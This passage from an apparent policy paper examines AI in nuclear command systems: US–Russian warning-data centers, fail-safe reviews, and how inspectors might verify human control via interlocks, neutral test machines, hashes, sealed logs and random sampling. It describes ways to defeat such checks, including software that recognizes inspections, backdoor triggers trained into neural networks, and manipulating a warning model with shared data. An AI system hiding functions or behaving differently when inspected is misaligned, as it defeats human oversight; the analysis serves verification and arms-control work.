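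American and Russian warning officers have worked together before over concerns about software. In September 1999 the two countries' defense ministers agreed to set up a Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability in Colorado because they worried that computers might misread the new date and produce false warnings or blank screens. Kozaryn (1999), in *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data*, reported that American staff would give Russian observers missile-warning information and news of other potentially destabilizing events, such as airspace violations. The center operated for a few weeks around New Year.

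In June 2000 Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin tried to make the arrangement permanent by signing a memorandum on a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians, with Russian support staff, would have worked around the clock. Each side would have supplied processed data, almost in real time if possible, on launches that its satellites and radars detected. For a ballistic missile, the data would have included the launch time, general type, launch area, direction, impact area and expected time of impact. The *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, also gave the staff the task of resolving "possible ambiguous situations". It barred them from specifying which sensor had produced the data, and neither government could pass the information to anyone else without the other's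 consent.

The center never opened. The presidents had left taxes and liability for later negotiation, and the memorandum did not allow construction to begin until the liability agreements were in force. According to Fox News, Pentagon official Philip Jamison said in 2001 that Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on imported equipment and accept liability for the building work. Missile defense was a larger obstacle. The Bush administration gave it priority over the center, and Russia refused to carry out the companion agreement on launch notices while the United States moved ahead with missile defenses in Europe. Talks resumed under President Obama but made little progress, and the two governments gave up after Russia violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

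Even a working center might not have calmed a crisis. The Cato Institute's *Reducing a Common Danger* objected that Russian officers might not believe American data showing that the United States had not launched a missile, and recommended helping Russia improve its own satellites instead. The objection is strong when the supplier of the data is also the suspected attacker. Shared data about launches by third countries would still be useful, because neither side has as much reason to lie about them.

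A shared data feed would also create a new danger for a military that uses AI to merge sensor readings. If officers fed a rival's data straight into their warning model, the rival could try to manipulate the model's output. Officers should instead display the rival's data separately and compare it with the model's assessment.

Alberque and colleagues conclude from this history that modest, clearly defined agreements between two states last longer than broad, intrusive ones. That favors a one-page incident notice over a joint AI warning center. Informal promises are a poor substitute for such agreements. Russia, for example, stopped its voluntary notices of missile and space launches for about two years when the United States and others did not provide their own (The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches*).

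### Briefings after a fail-safe review

A government could also share what it learns from a fail-safe review of its own nuclear weapons and command system. Reviewers have to look for safeguards that prevent a mistaken launch but still let a genuine order through after an attack.

The United States carried out a review of this kind in 1990–92. An independent commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, recommended more than 50 steps, according to Oxford Analytica's *US nuclear 'fail-safe' thinking may interest Russia*. Congress ordered another review in section 1644 of the NDAA for fiscal 2022, which required the secretary of defense to charter an independent advisory committee to examine the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, command networks and attack-warning systems. The aim was to find better safeguards against unauthorized, inadvertent or mistaken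 use, including use in response to a false warning (NTI (2022)). AI warning tools fall within that scope, though the order did not single them out.

NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* recommends that every nuclear-armed state conduct periodic reviews, and points out that each can begin without a rival's agreement. NTI has promoted the idea in Beijing and elsewhere. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) calls for regular reviews and argues that NATO allies and other states without nuclear weapons can press for them.

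Each government could then brief the others, perhaps at a P5 meeting, and give a shorter version to NPT members. The briefing could explain which systems the reviewers examined, whether the reviewers were independent of the nuclear commands, how many recommendations they made on AI and how many the military had carried out. One example of a fault that engineers had repaired would be more informative than a general assurance. The briefing should leave out unrepaired faults, because describing them would show an attacker where to look.

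The number of recommendations in such a review is easy to misread. Fifty might mean a dangerous system or unusually thorough reviewers, and none might mean that the military had kept the reviewers away from the worst problems. Comparing two reviews by the same state would be more useful than comparing two states. If an adviser's warning about shared data sources appeared in both reviews, the government would have to explain why nobody had fixed the problem.

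### Whether openness helps an attacker

The main objection to all these measures is that they could help an enemy exploit weaknesses in a command system. An enemy who knew which sensor data a model relied on could try to trigger a false alarm or hide a real attack. Knowing how long officers waited for confirmation could help it plan a strike to arrive before that wait ended. Even an incident report would show that a particular kind of error could cause forces to move.

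China's objections to launch notices suggest how governments might apply this argument to AI. On July 6, 2026, China fired a missile from a submarine into the Pacific. A US official later complained that China gave the countries it informed "only two hours' notice at best", while a Chinese diplomat said that China had given advance notice and acted responsibly (*US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026)). In August the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches. Their *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), published by the Latvian Foreign Ministry, maintains that regular notices do not constrain any country's military development or operational needs.

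The Global Times editorial *Whom do 41 countries think they are scaring?* (2026) cited analysts who saw the longer notice period as an attempt to probe China's nuclear secrets. This concern has some merit, because a day's warning gives a rival time to send ships and aircraft to record the flight. But China has had a launch-notification agreement with Russia since 2009, so it evidently accepts notification with a country it trusts more and objects largely to who receives the notice.

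The best reply to concerns about secrecy is that governments can share procedures without sharing code. They can disclose that a model's score never counts as independent confirmation of an attack while keeping the model's design, training data and sensor inputs secret. Under the existing agreements, governments already share useful facts without the dangerous details, for example by giving only a submarine's approximate position or omitting a sensor's name. The other side might also have already seen much of the activity described in an incident notice.

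Disclosing procedures can also be risky. If a state announced that its officers always waited for radar confirmation, an attacker would have a reason to disable the radars. The state could instead say that officers need two independent sources, without naming them. This would reveal less, but a rival would still learn that one faulty model could not confirm an attack by itself.

Secrecy can also be risky, because a rival may assume the worst about what it doesn't know. A government that wants its enemies to fear automatic retaliation would have little reason to publish a list of the functions that humans perform. It could still agree to report false alarms, since it has no interest in being attacked because of a software error.

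## How one state could check another's compliance

Verification means collecting evidence on whether a party is keeping its commitments and judging what it proves. This was fairly manageable for missile treaties because missiles, silos and submarines are large, take years to build and are hard to hide from satellites. A limit on AI in nuclear command would apply to what software does inside secret facilities, where an engineer could restore a forbidden function within minutes by installing an update. Inspectors could still get good evidence that a missile will not fire unless people act. They would find it much harder to prove that no machine had made the decision those people were carrying out, or that AI advice to leaders had stayed within agreed bounds.

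Little of the research on verification concerns nuclear command. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth give it one sentence in a 2022 report for the think tank CNAS, judging that limits on AI in nuclear command "would likely not be observable by an adversary". Neither Kimball nor Su and colleagues propose an inspection scheme, though they write about nuclear command at length. Kimball wants independent audits and regular reports from military officials on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, but does not say who the auditors would be or what they could see. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, the major nuclear-armed states were not discussing how to enforce human control. The detailed proposals come from research on autonomous weapons and large AI data centers, and parts of them do not fit a missile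 command post.

### What inspectors would have to prove

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25 inside similar canisters. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so the inspectors measured the neutrons coming through the canister wall, a test that anyone with the same instrument could repeat. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that there is no equivalent test for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods are not yet good enough for experts to accept the results as proof.

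*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that another researcher, Hickey, concluded from the same treaty that states should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. In nuclear command, that would be a reason to build the human step as a separate piece of hardware that inspectors can examine.

A promise of human control combines three claims: that no AI decides to launch, that the equipment physically requires a human step, such as turning a key, to fire a missile, and that AI advice stays within agreed bounds. Inspectors can prove the second claim most easily, because a key switch is a physical object in a known place.

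Launch crews turn their keys when they receive a valid order, so a machine that could write and authenticate an order would have made the decision to launch, even though people then carried it out. Inspectors would therefore also have to examine the place where orders originate, which is among the most secret parts of the system. Limits on AI advice are even harder to check, because a permitted tool and a forbidden one could run the same software and might differ only in how much officers rely on them.

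The table gives rough judgments of how much each method could contribute to each claim.

| Method | No AI takes the decision | A human step is required | AI advice stays within bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence | Occasional clues | Occasional clues | Almost nothing |
| Observed exercises | Some evidence, for the cases tried | Good evidence, for the equipment shown | Some evidence |
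| Inspection of interlocks | Some, if inspectors also see where orders originate | Strong evidence | None |
| Software tests on a neutral machine | Some evidence | Little | Some evidence |
| Sealed logs | Good evidence, for recorded events | Good evidence, for recorded events | Some evidence |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Some evidence | Some evidence | Probably the best available |

### Satellites and intelligence

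Satellites can find new radars, antennas, command bunkers and data centers without anyone's permission, but they cannot show what the computers inside are allowed to do. The Soviet Union tested its Perimeter system in November 1984 by flying a command rocket that radioed a launch order to a missile at another site. Foreign sensors could have tracked both rockets, but they could not have shown under what conditions the system would send the order or what role the crew had. The American public learned of Perimeter only in 1993, from Bruce Blair, a former US missile officer who had interviewed Russian specialists.

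A state might learn more from intercepted communications. If an order to raise readiness regularly followed a warning within two seconds, a machine was almost certainly issuing it, because no officer could read the warning and authenticate an order that fast. But a government that wanted to hide the automation could program a delay of a minute or two.

Intelligence is also hard to use in a dispute because publishing it may expose the source. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the 1987 treaty banned, but did not publicly name the missile until late 2017. An accusation about software would probably rest on a human source or a hacked network, and a government would protect either at least as carefully.

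Many researchers who study how to verify AI agreements focus on computing power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, calls this one of the most promising areas because developers need many chips to build the most capable models. A model that scores missile warnings, however, could run on a single server. Counting chips would show which states could develop the most capable models, but not whether they had connected one to a command network.

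### Observed exercises

A state could invite foreign officers to watch its crews at work. The UN disarmament institute has studied a related approach that needs no treaty. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) describes it as "demonstrative verification", in which the state sets out to prove its own compliance.

The most informative exercise for nuclear command would test whether the equipment can send a firing signal without the required human action. The crew would receive a simulated attack warning, followed by a valid launch order. At a moment the observers chose, the crew would take their hands off the controls, and instruments on a disarmed launcher would show whether a firing signal arrived. The observers could then repeat the exercise with only one of the two keys turned. In each test, the lack of a signal would be evidence that the equipment needs that action.

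Exercises could also test whether officers catch bad advice from an AI tool. The organizers could plant errors, such as a 95 percent attack score alongside an empty radar screen, and count how often officers rejected the recommendation. If a crew approved all 20 planted errors, it would not be in control of the tool, whatever its manual required. Rejecting most of them would be better evidence of control than any written policy, although the crew might have been expecting errors that day.

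A state could most easily cheat in an observed exercise by writing software that recognizes one. Volkswagen did this with millions of diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Launch equipment needs a test mode for ordinary training, so a state would have an innocent reason to give its software this ability. The state could also show observers an old console and keep a newer one elsewhere. Letting the observers choose the site and scenario at short notice would make both tricks harder.

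### Interlocks and two-person controls

The simplest interlock is a gap in the firing circuit that closes only when two people turn switches that are too far apart for one person to reach both. Software on the other side of the gap cannot close it. Inspectors could examine the switches, follow the cables to the launcher and test the circuit with one switch open.

Inspectors could check compliance without reading all the software. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt 2021), a paper on military drones, proposed dividing a system into "quarantine zones", which stay secret and which inspectors assume contain AI, and "verification zones", which inspectors may examine. A checkpoint between them would let through only agreed kinds of instruction. For example, it might let through target coordinates from an AI system but block an instruction to fire unless inspectors could trace it to a person.

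In a missile system, the verification zone would be the firing circuit, while warning and planning systems would stay closed to inspectors. This would suit a ban on launches by machines, because states could keep their AI tools and most of their secrets. Mittelsteadt warned that current systems may be too interconnected to divide this way, and that opening any part of them increases the risk of cyberattack. Both problems would be worse in a nuclear network than in a drone. Designing the division into a new command system would be cheaper than adding it to an old one.

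The main weakness of interlock inspections is that a launcher may have more than one way to receive an order. American land-based missiles can also take launch commands by radio from an aircraft, in case an attack destroys the underground control centers. The aircraft has a human crew, but inspectors who saw only the underground keys would miss it. They would have to start at the missile and identify every signal that could fire it, which would also show them which signals to block or imitate in an attack.

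Some safety locks don't prove that a person is involved. Su and colleagues cite permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, as a past case of cooperation on safety among nuclear-armed states. These locks keep out people and machines that don't have the code, but if a government stored the code in a computer, the computer could open them. A switch designed to be turned by hand is better evidence, though inspectors would have to check for a motor that could turn it.

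Physical controls have a big advantage over software because bypassing them takes work at every launcher. Inspectors could put numbered seals on the relevant cabinets and return at random times to check whether the seals were broken. A state would need many trips and technicians to rewire hundreds of silos secretly. Submarines would be harder to inspect, since inspectors could board them only in port and a crew at sea would have weeks to alter the equipment unobserved.

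Mittelsteadt also suggested checking subsystems for specialized AI chips, because their absence would imply that a subsystem was not running a demanding model. He recommended this only as a first pass, since ordinary processors can run AI too. It would be a poor test for nuclear command, where a small model that watches a few sensors may need no special chip and a launch device that follows fixed rules needs no AI.

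### Testing software on a neutral machine

Inspectors could ask to test a program to learn what it does, but its owner would not let them keep a copy. A neutral computer that both sides had examined might solve this. The owner would load the program onto it, the inspectors would run agreed tests, and the computer would show only whether the program passed. Both sides would then watch technicians erase or destroy the computer's memory.

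*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes small "trusted clusters" of computers for a similar purpose, with both sides guarding the hardware. It covers companies and states that use thousands of AI chips for months, a much larger activity than running a warning model. A neutral computer of this kind would still work at the smaller scale and would be much cheaper.

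The owner would have to trust the inspection machine not to leak secrets, and the inspectors would have to trust it not to give false passes. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faced the same problem from 1996 to 2002 while working on a device that would measure a warhead component and show only a green or red light. They made technical progress but never used the system for real inspections. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, a project of the Vienna research center VCDNP, notes that no treaty has yet covered the verification of warheads themselves. A partial remedy for the trust problem is to build several identical machines and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

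A program can also pass every test and still contain a hidden function. For example, it might behave normally until it receives one particular 64-digit string of zeros and ones. A computer trying a billion strings per second would need nearly 600 years to test all of the roughly 18 billion billion possibilities. Inspectors who could read the source code might find the instruction that checks for the string, but there might be no such instruction if a developer had trained the behavior into a neural network.

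### Hashes and later changes

Even an honest test covers only the copy on the neutral machine. To find out whether the command posts run the same program, inspectors could compare hashes. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. In Mittelsteadt's example, the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis produce a string of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can work backward from the string to the text, and in practice nobody can write a second text that produces the same string.

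The inspectors would record the hash of the program they had tested. Months later, they could compute the hash of the program in a command post and compare the two hashes without reading the code. A mismatch would show that the program had changed, but not whether the change was a violation or a routine repair.

The hash comparison fails if inspectors rely on the computer to report its own hash, because altered software could report the old one. They would need a separate device that reads the memory directly. Military security officers would be reluctant to connect such a device to a nuclear command computer, since it might also be able to copy or alter what is in the memory.

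An inspection shows only what software a computer contains at that moment. Scharre and Lamberth warn that a state could update its software as soon as the inspectors left, and they consider inspections a weak solution until someone solves this problem. Continuous monitoring might solve it, but a harmless update to a nuclear command system on the eve of a conflict could set off an alert and persuade the other side that its rival was cheating.

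Mittelsteadt suggested monitoring a computer without connecting to it, using a sensor that picks up the faint radio emissions the computer gives off as it works and reports unfamiliar patterns. In Pentagon-funded research, a similar technique detected more than 99 percent of malicious programs. But intelligence agencies use the same emissions to spy on computers, and militaries shield their most sensitive equipment to block these emissions. Governments would therefore be especially unlikely to accept the sensor in a nuclear command post.

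### Sealed logs

Inspectors could also check what people did instead of trying to prove what software might do. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) took this approach in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* because they thought it "virtually impossible" to prove that a weapon's software had no autonomous option.

In one proposed scheme, the operator's console records each attack. The record includes what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander. The state keeps the record, and a "glass box", whose design is public, stores only the record's hash and the time. A second box, on the weapon, logs when the weapon fired and receives the hash from the console, linking the weapon to that operator.

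Inspectors regularly collect the hashes but cannot learn anything about the attacks from them. If another state later claims that a weapon acted by itself, the accused state opens the record of that attack, and the inspectors compute its hash again. If even one character of the record had been altered, the new hash would not match the one collected earlier. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, added that inspectors might have a quota of random checks, so that a state could not safely neglect the records nobody had questioned.

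Gubrud and Altmann designed the scheme mainly for drones and other remotely operated weapons, and said that strategic matters might need stronger measures. A log of nuclear launches would be useless because, after a nuclear war, nobody would investigate who had launched the weapons. A useful nuclear log would have to cover peacetime events such as exercises, false alarms, changes in readiness and software updates.

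A log could have backed up State A's notice about the false missile warning that sent its bomber crews to their aircraft at 03:15. The system records what the screen showed, which officers responded and what they ordered, then seals the record with a hash. Every midnight, State A combines the day's hashes into one and sends it to State B. When State B asks about the activity it noticed at the bomber base, State A opens the 03:15 record, and State B checks it against the hash it already holds. A match shows that State A did not invent its account after State B asked.

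The details would matter a good deal:

- A single daily hash hides how many events took place. With a standard method called a hash tree, State A could open one record out of a million by revealing about 20 intermediate hashes and none of the other records.
- A short record is easy to guess. If an entry contained only a time, one of 1,000 officer codes and a yes or no, there would be fewer than 200 million possibilities for any one day, and an ordinary computer could try them all very quickly. State A would have to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it.
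- State A could hash the parts of a record separately, then reveal the officer's action without revealing the sensor data.

A hash proves that nobody has changed a record since State A sealed it, but not that the record was true. State A could film an actor at the console or leave an embarrassing event out of the log. Numbering the entries would expose a later deletion, but not an event that the system never recorded. State B could catch such an omission only by observing the event some other way, so logs work best for activity that leaves traces visible from outside, such as the bomber crews' movements.

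State A might also refuse to open a record. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself. Governments would be wary of that rule because they would sometimes have an honest reason to refuse, for example if a record would reveal a blind spot in their radar coverage.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Some violations would be known only to the people who built or used the system. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions but learned the program's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. The program had run for more than 15 years by then.

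Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programs and interviews as the methods closest to being ready, since neither needs new technology. But they doubt these methods would catch a small deployment of AI, because few people would need to know about it. A hidden function in a launch system might involve a dozen carefully chosen engineers, who would face severe punishment for speaking out. Mordechai Vanunu, the technician who exposed Israel's nuclear program in 1986, spent 18 years in prison.

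Interviews would be more useful for checking advice, because hundreds of officers would use the tool and know how it usually behaves. Inspectors could ask them separately when they last rejected a recommendation, what other data they looked at, and whom they had to tell. Coached officers might give suspiciously similar answers. A government could limit what inspectors learned by sending a security official to every interview, or by choosing officers who had never worked with the newest version. The inspecting state might also use the interviews to recruit spies, so both governments would have good reason to agree on the questions beforehand.

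### What random inspections would find

A state that could not afford to visit every command post might inspect a random sample. Suppose that 5 of 100 posts break the rule and inspectors visit 20. Their chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − Σ [C(5, k) × C(95, 20 − k) ÷ C(100, 20)] × (1 − r)^k,

where Σ means adding up the results for every k from 0 to 5. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, k is the number of rule-breaking posts that happen to fall in the sample, and r is the chance that inspectors recognize a violation when they visit one. The part in square brackets is the probability of each k, and (1 − r)^k is the probability that the inspectors miss all k violations.

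If they recognize every violation they see, r is 1 and only the term for k = 0 remains:

1 − (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.68.

If they recognize only 30 percent, r is 0.3 and the answer drops to about 0.27. A shortcut gives nearly the same number. Each rule-breaking post has a 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 chance of being visited and recognized, so the chance of catching at least one of the five is 1 − 0.94^5, or about 0.27.

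The 68 percent figure applies to missiles because an inspector who opens the right silo will see the extra missile. In the right command post, the computers and screens look the same whether or not the post breaks the rule. The violation might be a few lines of code among millions, a behavior trained into a model, or a network link that is off that day. Nobody has measured how often inspectors would recognize such violations, so the 30 percent figure is only an illustration, but the true rate for software is certainly well below 100 percent.

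Poor recognition also limits what extra visits can achieve. With perfect recognition, inspectors could reach a 95 percent chance of success by visiting 45 posts. With 30 percent recognition, they would have only an 83 percent chance even if they visited all 100. The calculation also assumes that each visit gives inspectors a separate chance to recognize a violation. If all five posts used the same trick, inspectors might recognize it at every one they visited or at none. Their chance of success with 20 visits would then be 0.3 × 0.68, or about 20 percent, and returning the next year would not help unless they had learned something new.

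False accusations make matters worse. A sample of 20 posts would contain, on average, one that broke the rule and 19 that did not. If inspectors caught 30 percent of violations and wrongly flagged 5 percent of compliant posts, they would average 0.3 correct accusations and 0.95 false ones per sample. About three-quarters of their accusations would be wrong, which would soon give the accused government a good reason to ignore them.

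Hashes could improve these odds if every post was supposed to run the same approved program. Inspectors would then only have to detect that a post's program differed from the approved one, and a trustworthy hash reading would almost always reveal that. Their chance of finding one of the five would return to about 68 percent. They would still miss a forbidden function in the approved program itself.

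Random sampling is the wrong way to find a violation in one central computer. Inspectors who visit 20 of 100 posts at random have an 80% chance of missing it. On every inspection, they should visit the few places that can originate a launch order and sample only the rest.

These calculations do not cover posts that a state never declared. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of lessons for AI treaties, Mauricio Baker recalls that the IAEA's early inspections concentrated on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. He was still cautiously optimistic about AI treaties, mainly because inspectors could track chips. That reason applies poorly to nuclear command, where a hidden server could be enough to run a prohibited system.

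### How much evidence would be enough

Using several methods would raise the chance of catching a violation. If three independent methods each had a 30 percent chance of catching it, together they would have a chance of about 66 percent. The actual chance would be lower. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater would choose whichever route the inspectors watched least. Interlock inspections, software tests and logs might also all depend on the same list of declared posts, in which case all three would miss a secret post.

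Paul Nitze, a senior American arms negotiator, said that verification should detect any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the cheater the benefit. For missiles, detection could take months or years and still be in time. But a state could activate a hidden launch function and use it within an hour, so periodic software inspections could not meet this standard. Interlocks come closer to meeting it because removing them from a whole force would take long enough for someone to notice.

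A ban on machine launches needs less strict verification than a limit on missiles, because a secret launch machine would give a cheater little advantage. The other side could reasonably accept a modest chance of detecting one. Software that gives advice is harder to verify, because cheating could bring an advantage and the evidence is weakest. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia has objected to putting terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" into international agreements on military AI, arguing that international law does not define them. Any serious check on advisory software would need those concepts or very similar ones.

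Inspections, like voluntary exchanges, could expose a state's weaknesses to a rival. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who see the trade-off between reassurance and exposure as an important obstacle to arms control. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how this problem can escalate in agreements on AI training. A state that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access. Daley proposes that monitoring systems separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what they collected. An interlock inspection could come fairly close to this if the inspectors saw only one circuit, but a software inspection could do so only if the neutral machine worked perfectly.

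Technical experts cannot decide how much doubt about compliance is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley explains that the numbers reflected how much risk each government would tolerate and did not come from seismology. The treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspectors.

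Politics also explains much of the variation among existing agreements. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 arms agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification was, using measures such as the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections happened automatically. START I scored highest, at about 59, followed by New START at 57. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, although the weapons it bans could kill enormous numbers of people. The scores measure effort rather than success in catching cheaters, and they depend on weights the researchers chose. Still, it is plausible that two rivals with similar forces and fears accepted more inspection than large groups of states did.

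For the most advanced civilian AI models, Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and inspections that follow a specific trigger to be more feasible than deep access to the models. This approach suits nuclear command even better. Two states could begin by inspecting interlocks at a few declared sites, exchanging hashes every night, and letting each side challenge a small number of records a year. These measures would check whether people still have to act before a missile fires, but checks on AI advice would be left largely to voluntary exchanges of information and each government's own auditors.

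States could test these methods before agreeing to use them. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He argues that AI would need much shorter rounds of testing. American and Chinese engineers could start with a mock launch console that contained no secrets. One team would hide a way around the keys, and the other would try to find it. The results would replace the invented 30 percent with a measured rate, at least for that console.

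## Why binding international limits have been slow to come

No treaty obliges a nuclear-armed state to keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons, although six of the nine have said publicly that humans should decide on their use. Some of the delay is normal. The General Assembly took up the subject only in 2025, and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers came nine years after Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue at a Red Cross conference. No nuclear-armed government is known to have proposed a treaty, which is harder to explain. Diplomats and scholars have suggested at least eight reasons. Rivalry among the major powers and the small gain they expect from a treaty seem to matter most. The difficulty of defining terms and verifying compliance matters less, at least for a simple ban on letting machines decide to launch.

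### Two bans without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a class of weapons but has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them alongside its nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly expanded its program. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments had no right to inspect the plant. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, did not acknowledge the military's responsibility until 1992.

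A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It also has no inspections. China was already offering such lasers for sale in 1995, but no army had used them on a large scale. Every nuclear-armed state except North Korea has since accepted the protocol.

The bans on blinding lasers and biological weapons are not close precedents for nuclear command. Both treaties banned weapons that most armies could do without, while a limit on AI would regulate how governments control weapons they consider essential to their survival. Supporters of the laser ban could also call on eye doctors to explain the injuries, whereas AI in nuclear command has had no victims. Governments still have time to ban machines that decide whether to launch before such machines become common, but software that helps with warning and planning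 is already common. The gains from cheating also differ from those under the biological weapons ban. A state can use a secret stock of anthrax in a war, but a secret launch machine can't deter enemies who don't know it exists.

### Verification

Governments may be unwilling to sign a limit that they cannot check. Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, argues that AI in command systems is hard to monitor with the inspections and missile-test data that earlier treaties relied on. Military and civilian AI are also becoming harder to separate. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that the Pentagon's plan to link its forces through shared data networks includes nuclear command. Inspectors would therefore have more software to examine.

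The two older treaties show that governments will sign limits they cannot verify if they care little about what they are giving up. Russia, India and the three Western nuclear powers did not mention verification when they explained their votes against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command.

In the same session, Brazil and Norway proposed a UN group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, which would first meet in 2027. Russia said it would not take part and would give the group's work no weight in future negotiations, according to UN Transcripts. The United States also voted against the group, citing its cost. A government that saw verification as the main obstacle would presumably want experts to study it. But Russia reasonably argued that it is hard to design inspections for a treaty before anyone knows its terms.

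Opponents of a treaty can also exaggerate doubts about verification. Daley cites Nancy Gallagher's history of the nuclear test-ban debate, in which opponents pointed out that a cheater could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but opponents could assume the conditions that most favored the cheater and treat any remaining doubt as fatal. Negotiators later failed to add inspections to the biological weapons treaty, partly because of disputes over trade secrets, biodefense and export controls.

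Verification is a better explanation for the lack of limits on AI advice, where cheating would pay more and be harder to detect.

### Secrecy about command systems

Russia told the UN that AI in nuclear command raised "extremely sensitive" issues and that nuclear-armed states should discuss them mainly among themselves. ORF's analysts observe that governments hide their progress with military AI to keep an advantage over rivals. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* applies a similar explanation to military AI in general.

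Secrecy has not prevented all agreements on nuclear command. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents and certain warning events, and China and the United States revealed no secrets when they affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons in 2024. Putting the same statement in a treaty would require no further disclosure unless they added inspections. There is also reason to doubt Russia's stated preference for talks among nuclear-armed states, since it has not announced any such talks.

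Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to rules on AI in warning and advice. Suppose negotiators proposed that officers must always have a source of warning data that no AI model has processed. Each government would have to check whether its own systems complied, and asking for an exception could reveal a weakness.

### Definitions of AI and human control

Russia and India both say that governments lack a common understanding of the main concepts. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons seem to support this view, since experts still had no agreed definition of these weapons after more than ten years. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes two of the disputes in 2025. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the definition, while most states wanted to drop it so that the rules would clearly cover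 weapons that only injure people or damage property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, because they worried that a definition without "identify" could include guided missiles.

Bruun and colleagues trace these seemingly technical disagreements to states' interests in how many weapons the rules would cover. If they are right, a better definition would not end the dispute, and governments that agreed on what to ban could probably agree on the wording. Older treaties support this view. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, without listing them. The laser protocol likewise depends on what a weapon's designers meant it to do. Negotiators could ban any device that orders a nuclear launch without a human decision, whether or not it uses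 AI.

Human control is harder to define. In Geneva, most states supported the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but some, including India and Israel, had reservations, such as whether it would require control during design and deployment as well as use. The phrase also lets states disagree about what each context requires. That flexibility may suit a rule on ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles, but it would be a serious weakness in a rule on nuclear launch.

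### The small gain from a treaty

Governments that already promise human control may see no need to negotiate about it. In their *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, the United Kingdom and the United States repeated their pledge but refused to support the UN resolution, and India (2025) did much the same when it abstained. Getting a treaty through the US Senate would also take a lot of effort for a rule the United States says it already follows.

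Governments have not worked for a treaty because it would change little. But such a treaty should be easy to accept, as the bans on biological weapons and blinding lasers were for many governments. The small gain therefore does not explain why three governments voted against a text that largely matched their own policy.

A treaty would also help because it could bind Russia, which says it keeps humans in control but has not promised to continue doing so. India itself has argued for binding commitments on another nuclear subject. It told the committee that moratoria on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that powers a nuclear explosion, are "voluntary, reversible and not verifiable", and that it would prefer a treaty. Promises of human control are also voluntary and reversible, although a treaty on AI might be no easier to verify than a pledge.

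### Automated retaliation

Some governments, most obviously Russia with its Perimeter system, may want to keep the option of automated retaliation. Former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev invoked the system by its Western nickname, "Dead Hand", during an online quarrel with Trump in the summer of 2025, according to the Belarusian news site Charter97 (2025). ChinaTalk's introduction to its interview with former US officials Vaddi and McGuire says the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command but Russia does. Russian sources also describe AI as useful for planning retaliation, according to research by Alice Saltini that ORF cites.

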